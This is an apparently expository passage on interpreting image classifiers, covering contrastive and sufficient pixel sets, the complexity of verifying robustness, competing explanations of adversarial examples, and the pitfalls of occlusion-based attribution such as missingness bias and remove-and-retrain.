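In the linear example of an object on a background, the image has 10,000 equally weighted pixels and a margin of 5. At an epsilon of 0.1, each pixel can lower the score by 0.001, so any 5,001 pixels can flip the label and no 5,000 can. The 1,000-pixel object is therefore too small to contain a contrastive set at this epsilon, even though blacking it out flips the label. At an epsilon of 0.5, any 1,001 pixels are enough to flip the label.

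Contrastive sets vary a lot in size in trained networks. Izza and Marques-Silva computed them for three networks that classify handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.08 or 0.15. The average set had between 66 and 572 of the image's 784 pixels, depending on the network. These sets are minimal, but a smaller one could exist elsewhere in the same image. For one traffic-sign image, the 100 sets they listed averaged about 59 pixels and together used only 160 different pixels. The sets overlapped heavily, so the sensitivity they found there was fairly concentrated.

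### Finding a sufficient set with adversarial tests

The restricted definition also gives a practical procedure for finding a sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva start with every feature fixed and free the features one at a time. After each step, a robustness tool checks whether any perturbation of the freed features within epsilon flips the label. If one does, they fix the most recently freed feature again. Otherwise it stays free. After one pass, the features that are still fixed form a sufficient set.

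The guarantee requires a tool that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, which rules out PGD. Complete verifiers meet this requirement, but they can take exponentially long, so in practice users set a time limit. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, that feature has to stay fixed. The final set of fixed features still guarantees the label, but it may include many that are unnecessary.

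*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods could compute truly minimal sets only for networks with 20 to 60 non-linear units. On a digit network with about 230,000 such units and an epsilon of 0.25, the standard procedure took about four hours per image and kept an average of 452 pixels fixed. The verifier timed out on every one of those pixels, so the procedure did not show that any of them was necessary.

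Their alternative leaves the undecided pixels free while it tests the rest, so the search can change more pixels to flip the label. It took about 74 minutes per image and found label-flipping perturbations for an average of 207 pixels. These averages cover only three images. The network was also trained to be verifiable, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

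### One fill is not every fill

The unrestricted theorem lets free features take any value, whereas ordinary occlusion uses only one fill for the covered region. If that fill changes the predicted class, this proves that the region contains a contrastive set. An unchanged prediction proves very little, because a different fill might still change it.

The 2019 paper reports an extreme case, using a network that distinguished handwritten 5s from 6s. In an image of a 5, the researchers selected a patch of 20 pixels and allowed each to be only black or white. Of the 1,048,576 possible fills, only all-white changed the label to "6". Filling the patch with black would have shown no effect, and random noise would almost never have produced the all-white fill. For an image of a 6 with a 7-pixel patch, only the all-black fill changed the label.

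*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) defines two kinds of sufficiency. A set of features is "baseline" sufficient if the label stays the same when all other features are replaced with one fixed fill, and "robust" sufficient if the label stays the same under every perturbation of those other features within a limit epsilon. Neither property implies the other in general, because the fill may lie far outside that limit.

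With a single fill, the hitting-set theorem can fail. Suppose a linear score has a margin of 5, covering region 1 lowers it by 6, and covering region 2 raises it by 6. Covering region 1 alone flips the label, so the theorem would require every sufficient set to include region 1. But covering both regions leaves the score at 5, so the label stays the same even when neither region is kept. The proof relies on the fact that if freeing some features can flip the label, freeing more features can too. That is true when free features may keep their original values, but not when the tester must replace all of them. The theorem therefore does not automatically apply to occlusion results, even if the tester tries every combination of regions.

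### How hard each kind of checking is

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, and researchers usually call a problem tractable if it has such a method. For a problem in the class NP, a proposed solution takes polynomial time to check, though finding one may take much longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would solve all the others in polynomial time, but nobody knows of such a method.

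Bassan and colleagues proved that finding a neural network's smallest sufficient set is NP-complete when the rest of the input gets one fixed fill. When the set must preserve the label under every perturbation within epsilon, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe contains harder problems. Checking a proposed set takes one run of the network with a fixed fill, but in the adversarial version it requires ruling out every allowed perturbation. Contrastive sets don't require this, because a single successful perturbation proves that a set can flip the label. According to the survey of earlier results in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding the smallest contrastive set is still NP-hard for neural networks, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

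*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) compares two kinds of occlusion that differ only in how the covered pixels are filled. It studies networks whose hidden units output either +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a weighted sum. In both kinds of occlusion, the covered region is a rectangular window that can be placed anywhere in the image. Uniform occlusion gives all covered pixels the same value, which can be any number, while non-uniform occlusion lets each covered pixel take its own value.

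| Fill | Work needed to check robustness in a binarized network |
|---|---|
| One value chosen in advance | One run of the network per window position |
| Any single value, shared by all covered pixels | Polynomial time |
| Independent values for the covered pixels | Deciding whether a flip exists is NP-complete |

Uniform occlusion is tractable because it has only one unknown, the shared value c. For a fixed window, the weighted sum at each first-layer unit has the form m·c + q, so the unit's output can switch only at c = −q/m. Between these switching points, the first layer's outputs stay the same, so the later layers' outputs do too. With N first-layer units there are at most N + 1 intervals, and testing one value from each covers every possible shade. In Goyal and Dutta's example, the two units have sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3 and switch at c = −1 and c = −1.5, so three test values are enough.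 For a 5 by 5 window on a 28 by 28 image and 1,000 first-layer units, checking every window position takes about 577,000 runs of the network.

For independent values, a fast method would also solve satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The proof uses a network that treats each bright pixel as true and each dark one as false, then evaluates the formula. The original image is labeled "false", so any fill that flips the label makes the formula true.

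A "yes" answer here means that some fill flips the network's prediction, so the network is not robust. One such fill proves this, and it can be checked by running the network once. Certifying robustness means showing that the answer is "no", which makes it coNP-complete, and no short proof is known to exist in every case.

The window in this proof covers the entire image, and its pixels may take any brightness. This amounts to an adversarial perturbation with the largest possible epsilon, so the hardness is not specific to small patches. The proof is a worst-case result about specially built networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check. The fast method for uniform fills is also limited, because it relies on units that output only a sign. In the more common networks, whose units output varying amounts, later layers can add more switching points.

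For binarized networks, the two results together imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine adversarial robustness from occlusion results, unless P = NP. A tester can compute every uniform-occlusion result in polynomial time. If an algorithm could then use those results to determine, also in polynomial time, whether any such network is robust to independent pixel changes, it would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

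## What does a flip caused by a tiny perturbation say about the features a model uses?

A successful attack shows that changing certain pixels can flip the label, but not why such a small change is enough. The perturbation may have added a faint copy of a pattern that the classifier uses on ordinary photographs, in which case the flip reveals something about what the classifier relies on. Or it may have exploited a weakness unrelated to such patterns. Researchers have proposed and tested several explanations, which differ on how much a flip reveals.

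### Many small changes that add up

In the oldest of these explanations, Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a picture has so many pixels that tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the score. Earlier work had blamed the strongly non-linear behaviour of neural networks. In their account, a linear model is vulnerable too if it has enough inputs, because it responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger.

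If this is right, a flip can depend on image size alone. Suppose a linear classifier's weights all have the same magnitude and are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Going from a 32 by 32 colour image to a 224 by 224 one multiplies the number of inputs by 49 and the sum of the absolute weights by 7. For the same margin, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that causes a flip becomes one seventh as large, while the smallest L2 perturbation stays the same.

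In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a limit on the robustness of every classifier, linear or not, for any class that contains at most half of all possible images of a given size. For 224 by 224 colour images, their formula implies that more than 99% of the images in such a class can be given a different label by changing about 630 of their 150,528 values. With 256 brightness levels, the corresponding L2 limit is about 6.3, close to the norm of a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255.

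The proof treats each possible image as a point and links any two images that differ in a single value. Adding every point within a certain number of steps to a set makes the set many times larger, and this number of steps is proportional to the image's width in pixels. Many images in a class therefore cannot be further than this from its border, because all the images within that distance of them would belong to the class, but there would be more of them than the class contains.

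Dai and Gifford point out that the limit also applies to a person labeling pictures on a monitor. It therefore reveals nothing about the features a particular network has learned. The limit also counts all possible images equally, and almost all of them look like static. A classifier could be subject to the limit and still be robust on every real photograph, so the theorem doesn't explain why the labels of photographs flip.

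*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also disputes the linear part of Goodfellow's argument. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions and the score is exactly linear within each. The paper found that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more of these regions than a random direction does, and concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. This result rules out exact linearity, but small effects could still add up much as Goodfellow described if the slope changes little from one region to the next. Such small changes would fit the near-linear behaviour that Fawzi's team measured over short distances.

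Pixel count alone cannot explain how vulnerable a network is to adversarial perturbations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. All take 3,072 input values, yet their accuracy under attack at 8/255 ranges from 0% to more than 70%.

Salvatore's team looked instead at how much of image space each network assigns to a class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the class probability passed 0.9, and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. The images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for an ordinary network, and in about 250 for the most robust networks. Real photographs of one class vary in about 10. If a class fills nearly every direction, any picture is likely to be close to it.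 The link between fewer directions and greater robustness is a correlation across trained networks, although the team also derived it for a simplified model in which each class is an ellipsoid.

They ran the same procedure on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. A string of random letters gave a region with as many dimensions as the phrase "a photo of a bedroom" did. No photograph shows the random string, so a picture can score highly for a description without containing anything a person would recognise as evidence for it.

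### Patterns that predict the class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that perturbations work by changing real evidence for the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the correct label across the data. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within a set limit, and non-robust if such a perturbation can reverse it. The shape of a dog's ears is probably robust, while a faint texture that people cannot see may be useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

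They tested the idea by training a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph and compute a small perturbation that makes the network predict it.
3. Replace the correct label with the target class. To a person, the collection now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on this collection and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

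| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content has almost no relation to the new label, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. The attack may also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, which would add a little visible evidence for the new label. Ilyas and his co-authors cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh that found this effect to be small.

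The third row is stronger evidence. In the new network's training images, every dog, for example, was perturbed towards "frog" and labelled "frog", yet the network classified 43.7% of clean photographs correctly. A network that learned from the visible content would have called clean dogs frogs and got nearly everything wrong, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that real frogs share.

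Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the CIFAR-10 result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are also widespread in medical data.

The perturbations came from the first network's gradients, so that network responds to the patterns in them. The second network's accuracy shows that the same patterns occur in clean photographs and predict their classes. On average, then, the first network's scores on clean photographs probably depend on these patterns to some degree, but in any one photograph the patterns may be absent or too weak to matter.

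*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses the objection that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another. The second network's accuracy might then come from the first network's behaviour, which the labels encode, and not from anything in the images. Ilyas's group replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot simply be recovering the first one's weights. It can copy the first network's useful features, which is what they had claimed.

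### Flips without a shared pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations don't have to contain such patterns. He trained eleven CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then attacked one of them. The attack pushed that network towards the target class while keeping the other ten networks' predictions correct. This should cancel any pattern that all the networks have learned, so that the perturbation exploits only weaknesses specific to the attacked network.

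At an epsilon of 8/255, the attack succeeded on its intended network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of its perturbations also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on ordinary PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on clean photographs, while a second network trained on his images reached 2.5%. The second network had learned to match the visible content with its wrong label, so it classified dogs as frogs. Both kinds of attack flip the label and look the same to a person, but only PGD's perturbations taught the new network anything about the target class.

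Nakkiran also built a task in which no useful fragile pattern exists. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands any perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, and perturbations with an epsilon of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The flips in this task come from overfitting, in which the network bends its decision boundary around individual training images.

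Ilyas's group accepted these results and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that such features would leave models vulnerable even if every other flaw were fixed.

To measure how often each kind occurs under an ordinary attack, Crawford's team (2026) trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. For each successful PGD attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, as a fraction of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the copies, so it probably exploits a flaw in one network. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture showed a different class. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.05.

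| Epsilon | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 2.3% |

So we learn the least about a model's features from the smallest perturbations. In an ordinary network, about half of the perturbations that flip the prediction at 1/255 hardly affect the copies, while almost all of those at 8/255 do affect them. An attack that searches for the smallest flipping perturbation, such as DeepFool, may therefore be more likely than an attack at a standard epsilon to find a flaw specific to one network.

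The two kinds also respond differently to mild changes such as flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. After such changes, images from ordinary PGD at 16/255 kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time, while images made with Nakkiran's method went back to the original label about 86% of the time. A tester can run this check without training extra networks, but Crawford and her co-authors warn that it depends on the network having seen the same changes during training and on how strong the changes are.

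### Do other ways of learning use the same patterns?

Even a pattern that transfers between networks may be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed Ilyas's procedure to build two versions of CIFAR-10, one with only non-robust features and one with only robust features. They trained networks on each version using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning matches two altered views of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. They then scored each network by training a linear classifier on its internal activations.

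They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary photographs. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The ratios calculated from the original 2019 results, which used only training with labels, were nearly equal at 0.854 and 0.823.

Part of the gap could arise because the non-robust features in the collection came from a network trained with labels. Li and his co-authors therefore repeated the test with features from the other three kinds of network. Features from a contrastive network also transferred poorly in the other direction, giving 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under training with labels.

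They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features of the images. This weakens the claim that perturbations contain general information about what frogs look like, but it has little bearing on whether a network relies on those features. A network trained on photographs in which every frog has a small watermark would rely on the watermark, even if it were useless for filling in hidden patches. A sensitivity test is meant to find what the tested network uses, including shortcuts.

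### Features that share space

A more recent explanation is based on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in the layer's activation space, but there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others, an effect called interference. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small.

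An attacker can greatly increase the reading for one feature by slightly raising many unrelated features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose the direction for "frog" has an overlap of 0.1 with the directions for each of 50 unrelated features. Raising each of these features by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "frog", although the picture has gained no frog-like content.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) first tested this in small artificial models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These models don't classify anything, so an attack succeeds by increasing the reconstruction error. The perturbation's L2 norm was 10% of the average input's norm.

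The experiments varied superposition by changing the share of features active in each input, because models pack more features together when each is rarely active. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training in turn reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average interference in an ordinary model was about twice that in a robust one.

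Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because adversarial training may simplify activations in other ways. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM hardly changed it. The increase is consistent with PGD activating many features slightly, but it doesn't show that the extra features caused the flip.

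Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the correct label after every attack. When the network had fewer hidden units than classes, PGD's perturbations closely matched the ones they had calculated from the interference, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 (1 means the same direction). When it had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any epsilon, because every change that flipped the network's label also changed the correct label.

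They then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. With only two dimensions before the final layer, interference predicted well how an attack would change the scores of the classes not involved in it (correlation 0.89). For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still worked. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, raised it to 0.79 without any built-in restriction. Stevinson's team conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

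If interference causes a flip, the perturbation may work through features that played no part in the original prediction. In the artificial task, attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data made the networks arrange their features in the same way. A perturbation that fools several networks may therefore exploit interference they share, so transfer alone doesn't show that it contains evidence for the new class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in the relabelling result similarly encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they didn't test this.

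### What a single flip establishes

Under all of these explanations, a flip gives a direction in which the margin falls and a minimum for how steeply it falls. If the margin is 3 and a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 flips the label, the average slope along that line is at least 3 / 0.5 = 6. If the margin is 0.3, the minimum is 0.6. When a flip is reported without the margin, readers can't tell whether the margin fell steeply or was small to begin with.

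A flip is evidence that the model relies on a feature only if the non-robust-features explanation is true of that perturbation, and the flip alone cannot establish this. The tester can check whether the perturbation also fools separately trained copies of the model and still works after small crops and rotations. If it doesn't, it probably exploits a flaw in one network. If it does, relabelling experiments can show whether perturbations of this kind carry patterns that predict the class in clean photographs.

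Even then, the evidence is about which patterns the classifier responds to in general. To show that it relied on a pattern for one particular prediction, a tester would have to weaken that pattern in the original photograph and see the margin fall. An attack can instead add a pattern that the photograph didn't contain, as it did to the background in the linear example.

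## What does a changed prediction after occlusion say about the features a model uses?

Covering part of a photograph can change a classifier's prediction for two reasons. The region may have held information that the prediction depended on, or the covered image may be off-distribution, meaning so unlike the training photographs that the output may not reflect the classifier's normal behaviour. For example, a grey square over the sail of a boat hides the sail but also adds a grey square to the image. The changed prediction is evidence about the features the model uses only if the loss of the sail caused it.

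The second cause can account for most of a drop. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the class. The first network failed mainly because its training data contained nothing like these images.

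Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that two classifiers can give identical outputs on every realistic image and still produce different occlusion results. The possible difference grows with the share of occluded images that are unrealistic, and it disappears if the hidden pixels are filled by sampling values they could plausibly have, given the visible ones. An occlusion map made with a black square may therefore reflect behaviour that never affects predictions on ordinary images.

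### One region, several fills

Occlusion can hide an object's importance when the fill matches the object's colour, as with a black dog under a black fill. Suppose a linear classifier recognises the dog against a pale wall by its darkness. The dog occupies 1,000 pixels, each with value 0 and weight −0.01, the wall's pixels have zero weight, and the bias is 5. The score is 5, so the label is "dog". Covering the dog with black leaves the score at 5, mid-grey lowers it to 0, and white lowers it to −5. A grey fill would have the same problem with grey objects.

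*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fill also determines which attribution map gets the best deletion score, even for a linear model. Replacing a pixel with black subtracts its weight times its value from the score, so the best maps multiply the gradient by the pixel value. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel instead changes the score by half the weight on average, whatever the pixel's value, so maps of the gradient alone are best. The adversarial formulas for a linear score don't depend on the pixel value either, so in this respect occlusion by added noise is closer to the adversarial test than occlusion with black is.

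### Predictions that follow the mask

In deep networks, the covering itself can also be evidence for another class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half of each image covered, a ResNet50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph of a flatworm was classified as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The network was partly classifying the mask, since scattered black squares look a little like a crossword.

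Jain's team call this effect missingness bias. Lost information is unlikely to explain it, because the labels also changed rapidly when the team removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

They compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, which lets a tester remove a patch without filling the gap. A convolutional network such as ResNet50 slides small filters across the picture, so it needs a value at every pixel. A vision transformer turns each patch, together with its position, into a list of numbers called a token. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can leave some out. The transformer usually kept its label even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old.

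Part of the difference comes from the architecture, since the transformer was also less biased than the ResNet when both received black patches. Dropping the tokens reduced the transformer's bias further. Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour or coloured noise instead made little difference to the ResNet's bias. Blur reduced it, but a person could still roughly identify fully blurred images, so blur also removes less information. The bias appeared at every patch size from 14 to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for the largest patches. It also persisted in an adversarially trained ResNet50.

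The bias can make an occlusion test useless for checking an explanation. LIME, a common attribution method, covers random sets of patches and fits a linear model to the resulting class scores. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight fill colours, and the top-ranked patches agreed across colours barely more than random choices would. Covering those patches then flipped the ResNet's predictions about as quickly as covering random ones. The transformer's predictions flipped fastest when patches were covered in the order given by its own LIME maps, and much more slowly when the order was random.

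Filling occluded regions with black can also distort a transformer's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after covering. Suppose the model labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but 90% of the covered ones. The bias is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the frequencies had not changed.

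Sridhar and colleagues' correction leaves the network unchanged. It multiplies the class scores by a small matrix and adds a constant to each, with both fitted so that a covered image gets the label of the original. For two classes this takes only six numbers, yet in several medical tests it reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did. They conclude that the bias is often superficial, in that the scores still reflect the evidence but are shifted towards one class. However, the correction is fitted to reproduce the original label even when the mask hides the tumour, so it may also offset some of the drop caused by lost information.

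### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker's team tried to separate the two causes with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the experimenter replaces the top-ranked fraction with the average colour. The experimenter then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. Because these networks have seen the fill during training, a fall in accuracy should come from lost information.

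They first checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed inputs in the order given by the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless inputs, 75% of the total, were gone.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three datasets of real photographs, training five networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of pixels removed. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, although they had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random.

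The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by their hulls. If the experimenter removes every hull and retrains, the new network can learn to use sails, and accuracy may hardly change. The experimenter would then conclude from ROAR that hulls are unimportant, although the original classifier depended on them completely. Hooker's group acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. They add that when accuracy doesn't drop, it may only mean that other pixels carry the same information.

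A map's shape can also improve its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, but it often improved the score. They attribute the improvement to ROAR's bias towards blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can compensate for scattered gaps more easily than for one large hole.

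Retraining also lets a network learn from the mask itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a fixed fill does not necessarily remove information, because a model can base its prediction on the pattern of removed pixels. For example, a grey patch that exactly covers a boat still shows the boat's outline.

### Measuring how reliable a fill is

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to rate a fill without retraining the model. To compute their R-OMS ("reference-out-of-model-scope") score, they cover randomly chosen superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels, until the whole image is covered. The score is therefore the deletion score of a random map. A high score means that the model can still recognise the class from what remains visible.

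They varied four choices and measured how much each one typically changed the score:

| Choice | Typical variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of superpixels | 0.037 |

The most reliable fill was plausible content generated by a diffusion model. In a vision transformer, its effect was close to that of dropping tokens. Pieces of other training photographs scored poorly because they did not fit the rest of the image, even though each looked natural on its own. Simple fills were more reliable with larger superpixels, which agrees with the weaker bias that Jain's team saw for large patches, while generated fills did better with smaller superpixels.

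Reliability also depended on how the model had been trained. A standard ResNet50 quickly lost confidence when regions were filled with the average colour, while a second ResNet50, trained on much more heavily altered images, still predicted the right class with most of the picture covered. A fill that suits one network may therefore give misleading results for another, even one with the same architecture.

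Blücher and colleagues then ranked attribution methods under 40 combinations of fill, superpixel number and model. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. Sorting the combinations by R-OMS grouped identical rankings together. When the most important regions were removed first, the combinations with high R-OMS all gave the same ranking.

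A lower deletion score is better, so if a random map scores 0.2, even a perfect map can beat it by only 0.2. When the least important regions are removed first, a larger area under the curve is better, and a perfect map could beat the random one by up to 0.8. Blücher's team therefore subtract the deletion score from the area under this second curve, which cancels out the random score. With this measure, the 40 combinations gave only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

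But a high R-OMS doesn't show that the fill removed anything. Given a hull and a mast, a diffusion model might paint another sail. The class probability would then stay high, and the sail would seem unimportant. Picard and colleagues therefore judge a fill both by how much information it removes and by how far it takes the image from the classifier's normal inputs. None of the existing fills they tested did well on both criteria, and generated content did not solve the problem either. Most of the fills led the classifier to predict some class confidently even when they covered the entire image.

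Their comparison used 11 fills and more than 15 attribution methods, a wider range than Blücher's, and the combined measure no longer removed all the disagreement. Deletion rankings changed a lot with the fill. Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the model's normal inputs, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images much closer to them. Insertion may therefore be more stable only because it gives high scores to maps that quickly restore a normal-looking picture. Picard's team propose computing a separate fill image for each model, chosen so that the features in the model's last hidden layer are zero. This improved the trade-off between the two criteria.

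### When a mask works as an attack

Occlusion can also raise accuracy. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by the gradient of the loss and replaced the lowest-ranked 10% with the average value. Accuracy rose from 99.03% to 99.6%, while replacing a random 10% of pixels lowered it to 98.4%.

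This removal probably works like an adversarial perturbation in reverse. For the lowest-ranked pixels, brightening raises the loss and darkening lowers it, so covering a bright pixel with a darker fill pushes the network towards the correct answer. Filling with the brightest value reversed the effect. Ranking pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, gave 99.0%, which is no improvement. The gradient was computed using the correct label, so the gain does not show that a tester could improve predictions on unlabelled images.

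Removing the highest-ranked pixels has the opposite effect. In a version with only the digits 0 and 1, Subramanian and colleagues ranked pixels by gradient times pixel value and replaced the top 30%. Accuracy fell to 22%. Guessing would get about half of these images right, so the edited images must have contained evidence for the wrong digit.

An optimiser can exploit this much more precisely. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wanted the smallest region whose deletion makes a classifier lose the object. They gave each pixel a mask value m between 1 (keep the pixel) and 0 (replace it entirely), then used gradients to minimise the class probability plus a penalty on the deleted area. With a constant fill, the change at each pixel is

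(1 − m) · (fill − pixel value)

This is an adversarial perturbation in which every pixel may move only towards the fill. The optimiser chooses how far each one moves.

The masks often worked by adding patterns to the image. In a picture of a cup, the mask added fine swirls along the rim. In another picture, it left a pole intact and added sharp marks to the sky. Both masks stopped the network from recognising the image correctly, but neither showed where the object was.

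The linear example of an object on a grey background shows how this can happen. Blacking out the whole background has no effect, but blacking out slightly more than 1,000 positively weighted background pixels can flip the label. A penalty on mask area would still favour the object in this example, because each of its pixels contributes twice as much, but that is not guaranteed in a deep network.

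Fong and Vedaldi prevented these patterns with four changes:

- They optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it smoothly. For a 224 by 224 image, this leaves 784 values to adjust instead of 50,176.
- They penalised differences between neighbouring mask values.
- They shifted the image and mask relative to each other by a few random pixels during the search, so that the result could not depend on exact alignment.
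- They used blur as the fill, since flat colours and noise create sharp edges more easily.

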